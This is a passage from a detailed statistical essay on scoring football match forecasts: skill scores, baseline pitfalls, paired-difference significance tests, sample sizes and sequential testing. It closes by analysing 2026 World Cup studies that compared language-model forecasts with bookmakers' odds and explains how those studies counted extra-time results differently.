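A method with a high share may still add no information to the market's odds. Pitcan tested this by blending the goals model's forecasts with the market's, multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. On six earlier seasons, the blend had its lowest log-loss when the goals model's weight was 0.000, and any weight above zero made the blend worse on both those seasons and the test seasons. The shots model also received no weight when blended with the market, though it received 35% when blended with the goals model. Both models contained useful information, but the closing odds already reflected it.

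The share is easier to interpret than a raw log-loss because a reader can understand "81% of the market's gain" without remembering what base rates score in Serie A. But it is only valid if both reference scores come from the same matches as the method's score. It is also erratic in small samples. If the market beats the base rates by only 0.02 over a few weeks, a method that beats them by 0.01 has a share of 50%, and a little luck either way would change that drastically.

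### Cautions about skill scores

The share is a variant of the skill score, which weather forecasters use widely. An ordinary skill score divides a method's gain over a reference forecast by the gain a perfect forecast would achieve. A perfect forecast has a log-loss of zero, so the skill score for log-loss is 1 minus the ratio of the method's log-loss to the reference's. The Serie A market's skill score against the base rates is 1 − 0.9620 / 1.0846 = 11.3%, and the goals model's is 9.1%.

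Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, makes three objections to this practice, one of which is that a perfect score is usually unattainable. Even a perfect model of football could give only probabilities, so 11.3% makes the market look much worse than it is. He says that the gain of a perfect probabilistic forecast would be a more useful denominator, but nobody knows what it is. For practical reasons, the share-of-the-gap scale uses the market's gain instead, so 100% is the market's level and the best possible forecast would score higher.

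He also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. In one example, he uses squared error to score two forecasters who make equally large errors on average in predicting a quantity. Over N forecasts, the expected skill score of one against the other should be zero but is −2/(N − 2), which is −25% for 10 forecasts and −2% for 104. The bias comes from dividing by a reference score that itself varies with luck. In his simulations, skill scores based on log-loss and the Brier score were also biased, but the plain difference between the two forecasters' scores was not.

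Wheatcroft's remaining objection is that the ratio loses information. The market's log-loss in Serie A was 0.1226 lower than that of the base rates, so the typical probability it gave to the actual result was e^0.1226 = 1.13 times as high (38.2% instead of 33.8%). Nobody could work that out from the 11.3% alone. He recommends reporting the plain difference, which is easy to print beside the ratio.

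MacKay also warns organisers about using skill scores to award prizes. Dividing by the fixed score of the one-third forecast only rescales a proper score, so it stays proper, but dividing by a baseline score that depends on the results can make the measure improper. Suppose an organiser divides each forecaster's log-loss by that of the base rates match by match, and averages the ratios. The divisor is 0.789 after a home win but about 1.3 after a draw or an away win, so errors on home wins count for more. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 45.4/27.1/27.5 would get the best expected score by reporting about 57.8/20.9/21.3. Dividing the season's totals instead nearly removes the incentive to exaggerate, since no single result changes the baseline's total by much.

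A bonus for beating the baseline by a set amount encourages forecasters to gamble, just as a winner-takes-all prize does, so MacKay says any reward should be proportional to the score. He also concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events, because rescaling the scores changes the penalty for forecasting errors as well as the baseline.

### How baselines go wrong

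A baseline can be too strong if its base rates come from the matches it is scored on. Probabilities fitted to the results of N matches have a log-loss about 1/N lower, on average, than the true long-run rates. The difference is a negligible 0.0004 over Pitcan's 2,660 matches, but 0.0026 over a 380-match season and almost 0.01 over a 104-match World Cup. At the 2026 World Cup, the most common result occurred in 47 matches, draws in 27 and the remaining result in 30. Using those frequencies as the forecast for every match gives a log-loss of 1.068, while MacKay's rates, which someone could have used beforehand, give 1.087. The error makes the method under test look worse than it is. It is easy to spot when the baseline's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the test results.

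Leaving the bookmaker's margin in the odds makes the market look too good. Compared with proportional removal, it lowers the market's log-loss by ln(1 + m), where m is the margin, or 0.049 for a margin of 5%. In Serie A, an error of that size would lower the market's log-loss from 0.962 to 0.913 and the goals model's share from 81% to 58%. By comparison, the removal methods that Goto and colleagues tested differed by at most 0.0013 for any one bookmaker. Leaving the margin in would also favour bookmakers with large margins. Summing the three probabilities for a few matches reveals the error.

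Opening odds are easier to beat than closing odds, as *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) points out, so a claim to have beaten "the odds" should include when they were recorded.

Some studies give the model the bookmaker's odds as an input and then compare its accuracy with the bookmaker's. A study's list of inputs shows whether it did this. Pitcan's 2018 study did, and interpreted a result close to the market's as a success. He now argues that such a model starts with the market's forecast, so if it does worse than the market, it has lost information. The right test for such a model is whether it beats the odds it was given.

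Authors can also choose a weak baseline after seeing the results. The usual one is the 33% for random picks, and Pitcan calculates that about seven points of the lead he reported in 2018 came from using it. A baseline of worldwide base rates can also be weak. Compared with using the league's own rates, it raises log-loss by less than 0.001 in the Premier League but by 0.035 in Algeria, where a method could gain that much just by learning that home sides win often. Authors can avoid choosing a baseline to suit the results by naming it, and the seasons that supply its base rates, before the first match.

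A study's baseline may also use a different log-loss formula. With Shelopugin and Sirotkin's version, the 2000 to 2017 base rates score 0.620 on the matches they were calculated from. A reader who mistook that for the usual log-loss would think that a forecaster who knew nothing about the teams had outperformed the bookmakers.

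## Testing whether one method's lead is more than luck

Suppose one method finishes a 380-match season with a log-loss of 0.975 and another with 0.985. The lead of 0.010 may reflect better forecasts, but it could have disappeared if a dozen matches had ended differently. Whether the lead is meaningful depends on how much luck alone would typically change it.

### Comparing two methods match by match

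The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Score both methods on the same matches, with the same formula and the same minimum probability. If either method has no forecast for a match, leave that match out for both.
2. For each match, subtract one method's log-loss from the other's. This is the paired difference.
3. Average the paired differences to get the lead.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the paired differences by the square root of the number of matches. This gives the standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves the lead.
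5. Report the lead with an interval of two standard errors on either side, which will contain the true lead about 95% of the time.

People often skip the subtraction and calculate an interval for each method's log-loss instead. The eight invented matches below show why that misleads.

| Match | A's probability for the result | B's probability for the result | A's log-loss | B's log-loss | B minus A |
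|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 0.511 | 0.562 | +0.051 |
| 2 | 28% | 26% | 1.273 | 1.347 | +0.074 |
| 3 | 45% | 44% | 0.799 | 0.821 | +0.022 |
| 4 | 72% | 68% | 0.329 | 0.386 | +0.057 |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 2.303 | 2.408 | +0.105 |
| 6 | 52% | 50% | 0.654 | 0.693 | +0.039 |
| 7 | 24% | 25% | 1.427 | 1.386 | −0.041 |
| 8 | 41% | 39% | 0.892 | 0.942 | +0.050 |
| Average | | | 1.023 | 1.068 | +0.045 |

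The standard error of the paired differences between A and B is only 0.015, so the interval for A's lead runs from 0.015 to 0.075 and excludes zero. Comparing the separate intervals for the two averages would miss this lead, because they overlap almost completely. A's average has a standard error of 0.22 and an interval from 0.58 to 1.47, while B's interval runs from 0.61 to 1.52.

The separate intervals are wide because an average over eight matches depends heavily on how many surprises they contain. When the outsider won match 5, both forecasters had a log-loss above 2.3. Subtracting one forecaster's loss from the other's in each match removes the luck they share, which here is nearly all of it. Treating the two averages as independent would make the standard error of the lead about 20 times too large.

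Few methods lead as consistently on real data as in this example. With only eight matches, the interval should extend 2.4 standard errors each way instead of 2.

Bootstrap resampling can replace the last two steps. A computer draws 380 matches at random from the season's 380, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their paired differences. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Each drawn match must keep both methods' scores, since drawing separately for each method would lose the pairing. Resampling is most useful when a few paired differences are much larger than the rest, for example because one method gave a 1% chance to an outsider that won. It can't account for shocks that didn't occur in the sample.

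### How many matches a small lead needs

In an earlier example, the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win were 45%, 27% and 28%, and a forecast of 50%, 25% and 25% had a log-loss about 0.005 higher per match, on average, than a forecast of the true probabilities. In a single match, the true probabilities score better by 0.077 after a draw and 0.113 after an away win, but worse by 0.105 after a home win. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.10, about 20 times their average.

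These two numbers are related. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k and e(k) the small error in the other forecast. Let D be the average log-loss lead of the true probabilities over that forecast, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

1. As an earlier section showed, D is roughly half the sum of e(k)²/q(k).
2. If outcome k happens, the paired difference is about −e(k)/q(k), and its square is e(k)²/q(k)².
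3. Weighting each square by q(k) gives an average of Σ e(k)²/q(k), which is 2D. The variance is this average minus D², which is negligible.

So the paired difference has mean D and variance about 2D. In the example, D is 0.0051 and the variance is 0.0102. *The Projected Power Method* (2016) proves this approximation for any two close distributions over a finite set of outcomes, as long as no probability is near zero. Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues show in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) that the variance is exactly 2D for normally distributed measurements if the two models differ only in their means.

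Over N matches the standard error of the lead is √(2D/N). Setting D equal to two of these standard errors gives

N = 8/D.

A lead of 0.005 therefore needs about 1,600 matches, more than four Premier League seasons, to average two standard errors. The measured lead will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true lead has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes 15.7/D matches, or about 3,100 for a lead of 0.005.

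| Matches | Smallest true lead that averages two standard errors | If the true lead is 0.005: chance that the better forecast is ahead | If the true lead is 0.005: chance that its lead is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 (a World Cup) | 0.077 | 69% | 7% |
| 380 (a league season) | 0.021 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 98% | 52% |
| 3,100 | 0.0026 | 99.7% | 80% |

Over the 104 matches of a World Cup, the standard error of the lead is about 0.01 for forecasts this close. An observed lead must exceed 0.019 to be significant, nearly four times the true lead of 0.005. So if a small study finds a significant difference between two similar methods, the true difference is probably smaller.

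A looser standard requires only that the better forecast be ahead. *The bivariate K-finite normal mixture "blanket" copula* (2019), which compares models of how two quantities depend on each other, calculates the sample size needed to tell two models apart with 95% probability. With a lead of D and a variance of 2D, that is about 5.4/D matches, or 1,080 for a lead of 0.005.

Samandar and colleagues warn against treating any fixed divergence as the point at which a difference becomes detectable. Cosmologists have used total divergences between 1 and 4.6 as that threshold. With a lead of 0.005 per match, the total reaches 1 after 200 matches, when the better forecast would be ahead only 76% of the time. The 8/D rule corresponds to a total of 8.

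These figures are for log-loss, which also found the perfect forecaster in fewer matches than the Brier score or the RPS in Wheatcroft's simulations.

### When both forecasts are wrong

The 8/D rule assumes that one of the two forecasts gives the true probabilities. In practice both are wrong, so the size of the lead depends on how much closer one is to the truth, while the noise depends on how much the forecasts differ from each other. Two methods can differ a lot and still be almost equally wrong, in which case the lead is small and the noise is large.

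An earlier section compared forecasts of 50/27/23 and 51/21/28 when the true probabilities were 45/27/28. The 50/27/23 forecast leads by an average of 0.0039 in log-loss, and the variance of the paired difference is 0.028, so the lead needs about 7,500 matches to reach two standard errors. The rule gives only about 2,100 because it assumes a variance less than a third as large.

In general, the number of matches needed is N = 4 × variance / lead². A scorer can estimate the variance from the first few hundred matches, or before any are played by treating the market's probabilities as correct.

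The rule occasionally overestimates how many matches are needed. If two forecasts err in the same direction and one errs twice as far as the other, the lead is large compared with the gap between the forecasts, and about a third of 8/D matches is enough.

### Comparing picks

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If both methods pick the home side, they are both right or both wrong, and the paired difference is zero. Only matches where their picks differ help show which method is more accurate.

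Suppose two methods, A and B, forecast a 380-match season and pick different outcomes in 30 matches. A is right in 15 of these, B in 8, and neither in the other 7. A gets 7 more matches right than B, so its accuracy is 1.8 percentage points higher.

McNemar's test uses only the 23 matches in which exactly one method was right. If the methods were equally accurate, either one would be equally likely to be right in each of these matches. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would then be 21%, so A's lead could easily be luck. For the chance to fall below 5%, the split would have to be at least 17 to 6, a lead of 11 matches or 2.9 percentage points of accuracy.

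The difference in accuracy between the two methods has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Separate intervals would again be misleading. Each method's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the standard error of the difference would be 3.6 points if the methods were independent.

Even with the right test, accuracy needs many matches to separate good methods, because their picks mostly differ in close matches. Suppose A and B pick differently in 30 matches a season, and in those matches A's pick has a true probability of 37% and B's 35%. A would need about 7,200 such matches, or 240 seasons, to get two standard errors ahead. If the probabilities were 42% and 32%, it would need about 300, or ten seasons. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting successes "an extremely inefficient procedure for comparing prediction ability".

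*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* reports that the four language models it tested made the same pick in 96 of the 104 matches. ChatGPT and Grok agreed on every match, so more matches like these could not separate them on accuracy, though their probabilities, and therefore their log-losses, differed. No two models disagreed on more than eight matches. If one model were right in seven of those eight and the other in one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. One model could therefore pass McNemar's test at the 5% level only if the other was right in none of the eight.

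### Luck and skill in tournaments

MacKay calculates how long luck can hide a large difference in skill under the Brier score. In his example, every question has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time, and a second forecaster is always 10 points off.

Suppose the true probability on every yes-or-no question is 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50%, and another is always off by 10 percentage points. Measured by squared error, the perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on every question. The other scores 0.16 or 0.36, which averages 0.26, only 0.01 worse. But that score varies by 0.10 either side of its average on each question. After 100 questions, the standard error of the average is 0.01, the same size as the gap, and the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one. After 400 questions, the chance is about 2%.

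The 8/D rule gives the same answer. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.0204 to the expected log-loss, and 8 divided by 0.0204 is 392 questions.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in a real contest, so MacKay also derives a limit that doesn't depend on them. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard error of the difference between their average squared errors over N questions is at most δ/√N. With a typical gap of 10 percentage points and 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01, so a lead of 0.02 or more is unlikely to be luck.

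MacKay applied this to the contest his department at York ran for the 2010 World Cup. He won with a Brier score of 0.596 on the scale from 0 to 2, 0.004 better than second place. He estimates that the winner of a 64-match contest needs a lead of about 0.04 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. He thinks the leading 15 to 20 players could be ranked only to within three to five places.

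He also says that, to protect his lead with a few matches left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and later realised that they were almost exactly the bookmakers'. The runner-up had been submitting probabilities taken from the odds all along, so the paired differences for those matches must have been close to zero, and the runner-up had little chance of catching up.

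A lead is more likely to be luck when there are many contestants. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant who was typically 10 percentage points off beat one who was 15 points off about three quarters of the time. In tournaments with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won.

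The best contestants' forecasts are all close to the truth, so they get nearly the same score and in effect count as one contestant. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but there are many of them and their scores vary more. By chance, a few will err mostly in the direction of what actually happened. If every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster totals 25 over 100 questions, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. With hundreds of such contestants, some will land about three standard deviations below their average, and Aldous expects a winning total of around 23.

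The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When the errors ranged from 5 to 35 points or more, better forecasters did win more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also points out that his model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. Many football contestants look at the same odds, and shared errors leave fewer independent chances for a lucky winner, so the paradox is probably weaker in a real football contest than in his simulations.

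Forecasts of who will win a tournament provide even less evidence, because there is only one champion. In *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, Ekstrøm, Van Eetvelde and colleagues (2021) give the example of a forecast that made Germany the favourite for the 2018 World Cup at 13.5%. The forecast looked wrong when Germany went out in the group stage, but it had given an 86.5% chance that Germany wouldn't win. They propose a version of the RPS that scores the probabilities for every team's finishing position. This uses far more information, but one team's position depends on the others', so 32 teams provide less evidence than 32 independent results would.

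### Comparing many methods at once

A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a lead significant if its p-value is below 5%, which means a lead of more than about two standard errors. This threshold is only valid for a single comparison. If 20 independent methods are exactly as good as the market, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will show a significant lead over it.

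Physicists and astronomers use the term "look-elsewhere effect" for a problem in searches that scan many possible signals. Samandar and colleagues explain that noise nearly always matches one of the signals to some extent, so a candidate has to stand out from the best match that noise typically produces. A wider search therefore requires a stronger signal.

Holm's correction is a simple way to account for making several comparisons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, neither that lead nor any after it counts as significant.

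| Method compared with the market | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No |
| D | 0.030 | not tested | No |
| E | 0.200 | not tested | No |

Four of the five methods would have passed at 5% if tested alone. After the correction, the chance of any false claim is at most 5%, however strongly the methods' scores are correlated. The simpler Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.01 and would have rejected method B as well.

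With ten comparisons, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.005, which takes a lead of 2.8 standard errors. The 8/D rule for the number of matches needed then becomes about 16/D, or about 3,200 matches for a lead of D = 0.005.

The number of comparisons should include every variant, score and subset of matches that someone tried. A researcher who tests 30 settings of a model and publishes the best one has made 30 comparisons, even if the paper mentions only one. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the settings on earlier matches and test a single model on new ones.

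### Several forecasts of one match

The World Cup benchmark collected 416 forecasts from four models, but they covered only 104 matches. Pooling the models' paired differences against the market and treating them as 416 independent observations would give half the standard error of a single model. If any two models' paired differences on the same match have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the four models actually reduces the standard error by only 8%, so the pooled interval would be little more than half as wide as it should be.

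The same mistake is possible with repeated runs of one model, with forecasts made three days and one day before kick-off, or with differently worded prompts. The easiest solution is to average the paired differences within each match and then treat the match as the unit. Resampling whole matches, with all of their forecasts, has the same effect. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) applies this method to a different problem, calculating intervals from 2,000 resamples of nine families of questions and keeping the translations and repeats of each question together. However, bootstrap intervals based on as few as nine units tend to be too narrow.

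Matches can also be related through the teams, since a model that overrates one club will probably do so in all 38 of its league matches. Whether this matters depends on what the scorer wants to know. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, estimate the average lead on the events that took place, given their true but unknown probabilities. As long as the forecasts precede the events, the luck in one result doesn't carry over to the next. The average paired difference is then approximately normal over many events, even if the forecasters learn from earlier results. MacKay's limit on the noise comes from the formula in that paper.

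Their interval tests whether the lead on these matches was luck. It is harder to tell whether the method will also lead next season, because it may have overrated a club that happened to decline. To judge this, the scorer can calculate the lead for each season and see how much it varies, or resample whole seasons, though seven seasons then count as only seven observations.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

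Published comparisons often cite a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It is essentially the procedure described above, dividing the average paired difference by its standard error and comparing the result with a normal distribution. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2022) applies the test to day-ahead forecasts of electricity prices, describes it as a t-test and uses the plain standard deviation of the paired differences.

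The test changes when forecasts are made several rounds ahead. Someone who forecasts four rounds at once can't correct an error until all four are over, so paired differences in neighbouring rounds may be correlated. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) describes the usual adjustment, which for forecasts h steps ahead includes correlations between paired differences up to h − 1 steps apart. If neighbouring rounds have a correlation of 0.2 and more distant ones have none, the variance of the average is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as large, and the standard error is 18% larger. Matches played on the same day have no natural order, so it makes sense to average the differences within each round before applying the adjustment.

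The test assumes that the paired differences behave in much the same way throughout the period, which is doubtful if one of the methods improves or a competition changes its format. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) also argues that such tests may not be appropriate for complex models whose parameters have to be estimated from data. For probabilities fixed before kick-off and compared over a thousand or more matches, these objections matter less than the number of matches. A small sample causes more trouble, as does stopping the comparison at a convenient moment.

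### Stopping when ahead

All the tests so far assume a number of matches fixed in advance. In practice, people update the table every week and announce a result when it looks convincing. If two methods are equally good and someone tests them after each of ten equal blocks of matches, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19% instead of 5%. With 50 blocks it is 32%, and someone who never stops checking will eventually find a significant lead for one of the methods.

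In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) ran simulations of 10,000 rounds in which the better forecaster changed from time to time. As the rounds went on, the chance that an ordinary 95% interval had been wrong at least once rose far above 5% and kept growing.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average lead at every point, not just at one chosen in advance. A scorer can therefore check it after every match and stop at any time.

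In this test, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that method A is no better than method B. If the claim is true, no strategy makes money on average, whenever the gambler stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call this total an e-value, and a large one is evidence against the claim.

The ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave to all the results so far is a simple e-value. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.010 over 380 matches gave a ratio of about 45. A ratio at least that large would occur at most once in 45 times if the trailing forecaster's probabilities were exactly right. The same lead is much weaker evidence that the leading forecaster is better, because for two close forecasts it is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

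Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better on average, and assume nothing about how the forecasts or results arise. They distinguish this from an earlier sequential test by Henzi and Ziegel, which tests the claim that one forecaster is never better than the other. If a forecaster is clearly worse on six days of the week but slightly better on Sundays, Henzi and Ziegel's test will eventually reject that claim, even though the forecaster is worse overall.

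Their main example compares the website FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by betting odds for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019. The odds had a lower average squared error, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the e-value was 2,979. The confidence sequence took about 10,000 games to exclude zero, which is roughly four baseball seasons or 26 Premier League seasons.

Being able to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. If the paired differences are normally distributed with a known spread, the simplest boundary that Choe and Ramdas use is at best about 3.0 standard errors from the average, compared with 2 for an ordinary interval. Replacing 2 with 3.0 in the sample-size calculation turns 8/D into about 18/D, so a lead of 0.005 would need about 3,700 matches instead of 1,600. In return, a scorer can stop much earlier if the lead turns out to be larger than expected.

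Forecasts made several steps ahead are harder to monitor in this way. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), which uses e-values to check calibration, explains that multiplying the evidence from successive forecasts is not valid when the forecasts overlap, and that the corrections can make the test much weaker. If several methods are being compared, *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) provides a version of Holm's correction that allows continuous monitoring.

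The main results of Choe and Ramdas also require scores with a fixed limit. Log-loss has one if every forecast must give each outcome a probability of at least 1%, because the log-loss for a match then can't exceed about 4.6.

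## Reading published comparisons: league contests and the 2026 World Cup

Published tables usually rank forecasters by average score and give no standard error for the differences between them. Readers can often estimate this error from the number of matches, and it tends to be larger than the differences between the top forecasters.

### League contests

The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge ranked entries by RPS on 206 league matches. Hubácek and colleagues won with 0.2063, and Anthony Constantinou's model Dolores came second with 0.2083. Calculating the exact standard error of that 0.0020 lead requires both sets of forecasts, but a rough estimate is enough to judge the lead.

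Suppose the two forecasters' home-win probabilities typically differed by five percentage points, and their away-win probabilities by five points in the opposite direction. At the base rates of the 2000 to 2017 data, the paired difference in RPS would have a standard deviation of about 0.042. Dividing by √206 gives a standard error of 0.0029, so the winner's lead would be 0.7 standard errors. It would reach two standard errors only if the forecasts typically differed by less than 1.7 points.

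Ranking by accuracy would have produced a different winner. Hubácek and colleagues predicted 108 results correctly and Constantinou 106, while the third-placed entry, with an RPS of 0.2087, predicted 111. These gaps are also too small to mean much.

The organisers held another challenge in 2023, covering 736 matches. Contestants forecast exact scores in one task and gave probabilities of a win, draw and loss in the other. Under the same assumption about how far the forecasts differ, a lead in RPS would have to exceed 0.0031 to be significant, compared with 0.0058 in 2017. A lead of 0.0020 would need about 1,750 matches to be significant. A contest this size can therefore separate good entries from poor ones, but not the top two if they are as close as they were in 2017.

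Comparisons with bookmakers have had clearer results. Elo ratings, which come from chess, rise after a win and fall after a defeat, with the largest changes after surprising results. In *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football* (2010), Hvattum and Arntzen converted the difference between two clubs' ratings into probabilities and compared them with several benchmarks, including betting odds. The ratings were a useful summary of past results, but forecasts based on the odds were more accurate.

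Pitcan's Serie A results also favour the market, which beat his goals model in all seven test seasons. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win all seven seasons only once in 64 times.

### Three studies of the same World Cup

Three research groups collected forecasts from language models before each of the 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup, so no model could have learned the results in training.

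*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, by Ding, Guo and Xu, covers the consumer versions of four assistants: Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. About 24 hours before kick-off, each assistant searched the web, gave three probabilities and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. The comparison forecast comes from bookmakers' pre-match odds. For the knockout rounds these were opening odds, mostly from one bookmaker.

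For *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues sent automated requests to seven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Large. Each model forecast every match 12 times, once for each combination of web search (on or off), three forecast times and two prompt versions. This produced 8,736 forecasts, but they cover only 104 matches. The researchers also combined the closing odds of 15 to 25 bookmakers per match into a market forecast.

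Wang and colleagues asked six models to choose one outcome for each match and make six other bets, such as one on the exact score. They didn't ask for probabilities, so nobody can calculate a log-loss for these answers.

All of these are versions that the researchers tested in June and July 2026. The results say little about newer models.

### When accuracy and log-loss disagree

The table shows the scores that Ding, Guo and Xu report, converted from percentages to numbers of correct picks.

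| Forecaster | Correct picks, all 104 matches | Log-loss, all matches | Brier score, all matches | Correct picks, 72 group matches | Log-loss, group matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 71 | 0.803 | 0.4706 | 48 | 0.826 |
| Claude | 69 | 0.806 | 0.4705 | 46 | 0.828 |
| Market | 71 | 0.807 | 0.4688 | 48 | 0.827 |
| ChatGPT | 71 | 0.814 | 0.4729 | 48 | 0.838 |
| Gemini | 68 | 0.820 | 0.4828 | 45 | 0.820 |

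ChatGPT had two more correct picks than Claude, but Claude had the better log-loss and Brier score. In the group stage, Gemini had the fewest correct picks but the best log-loss.

ChatGPT's lead of two correct picks over Claude comes from only two matches. The four models' picks differed in eight matches, and each time one model disagreed with the other three. That model was Gemini six times and Claude twice. ChatGPT and Claude therefore disagreed only twice, and ChatGPT must have been right both times. If the two models were equally good at such matches, there would be a 50% chance that the same one was right both times.

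The market had the best Brier score but the third-best log-loss. Claude was 0.001 ahead of it on log-loss, but would have been about 0.005 behind without Spain's 0–0 draw with Cape Verde. Claude had given that draw a 13% chance and the market had given it 6.9%, a log-loss difference of 0.639, or 0.006 when averaged over all 104 matches.

### A lead after eighteen matches

The published data file *WC2026 Agents* gives each model's probabilities and the market's for every match, so anyone can calculate the paired differences. The table shows these differences between Claude and the market for the first 18 matches in the file. A positive difference means Claude had the lower log-loss.

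| Match | Claude's probability for the result | Market's probability for the result | Market's log-loss minus Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain 0–0 Cape Verde | 13% | 6.9% | +0.639 |
| Australia 2–0 Türkiye | 30% | 19.0% | +0.459 |
| Ivory Coast 1–0 Ecuador | 32% | 26.8% | +0.177 |
| South Korea 2–1 Czechia | 43% | 37.0% | +0.151 |
| Saudi Arabia 1–1 Uruguay | 21% | 24.8% | −0.165 |
| Haiti 0–1 Scotland | 53% | 63.0% | −0.172 |
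| The other 12 matches together | | | −0.041 |
| Sum | | | +1.049 |

Claude's log-loss over these 18 matches was 1.046. The market's was 1.105, which is worse than assigning each outcome a probability of one third. Eight of the matches were draws, more than either set of forecasts implied.

A comparison published at this point could have shown Claude beating the bookmakers by 0.058 a match. But the standard error of that lead is 0.047, and without the top two rows of the table Claude would have been behind. By the end of the group stage, the bookmakers were 0.001 ahead.

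The paired differences in these 18 matches have a standard deviation of 0.20. If that is typical of the whole tournament, the standard error of a lead over 104 matches is about 0.02. The best and worst log-losses in the full table differ by only 0.017, so the study can't establish which of the five forecasters was best.

### Why the market's scores differ between studies

The three studies report different results for the market in the same 104 matches. Its favourites won 71 times according to Ding, Guo and Xu, 67 times according to Wang and colleagues and 66 times in *LLM-SoccerArena*. Ding, Guo and Xu give the market a Brier score of 0.469, while *LLM-SoccerArena* gives 0.498. The difference of 0.029 is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models that Ding, Guo and Xu compared.

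The odds came from different sources and times, which could explain some of this. But the knockout results show that the studies also counted extra time differently.

SixOneFive Soccer's *Ranking every match of the 2026 World Cup knockout rounds*, a fan site's list, describes all 32 knockout matches. Four of them went to penalties and five ended with a winning goal in extra time. Nine were therefore level after 90 minutes and should count as draws:

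- Penalties: Germany v Paraguay, Netherlands v Morocco, Australia v Egypt, and Switzerland v Colombia.
- Extra time: Argentina v Cape Verde, Belgium v Senegal, Argentina v Switzerland, Norway v England, and the final between Spain and Argentina.

There were 20 draws in the group stage and nine in the knockout stage, 29 in total. *LLM-SoccerArena* gives a draw rate of 27.9%, which is 29 of 104 matches, so it correctly counted all nine knockout draws.

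Wang and colleagues state that extra time never counts, but they must have recorded Argentina's and Belgium's extra-time victories in the round of 32 as ordinary wins. They list 27 draws instead of 29, and both missing draws are in that round, where they have three instead of five. The three matches that went to penalties would be draws under either rule. The paper also reports that picking the bookmaker's favourite was right in 13 of the round's 16 matches. Only 11 of those had a winner after 90 minutes, so a method that never picks a draw can't have been right more than 11 times. Wang and colleagues did count the later extra-time matches, including the final, as draws.

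Ding, Guo and Xu also say that they use the 90-minute result, but their figures contradict this. They credit the market with 23 correct picks in the 32 knockout matches. Only 23 of those matches had a winner after 90 minutes, and the paper lists three of them as defeats for the favourite: Norway's win over Brazil, Belgium's over the United States and Spain's over France. The market could therefore have been right at most 20 times, unless it had made the draw the most probable result in some matches, which odds almost never do.

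At least three of the five extra-time wins must therefore have counted as correct picks, and the totals suggest that all five did. The market's 71 correct picks are exactly five more than the 66 in *LLM-SoccerArena*, as would happen if the favourite won all five matches in extra time and the researchers recorded each as a win.

| Study | Correct favourites as reported | Extra-time wins counted as correct | Correct favourites after 90 minutes |
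|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Guo and Xu | 71 | 5 (at least 3 are certain) | 66 |
| Wang and colleagues | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| *LLM-SoccerArena* | 66 | 0 | 66 |

The remaining difference of one match probably comes from how the studies chose the favourite. Wang and colleagues used a handicap line, a bet in which the stronger team starts with a notional deficit, while the other two studies used the odds for a win, draw and loss.

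### How much of the Brier gap does extra time explain?

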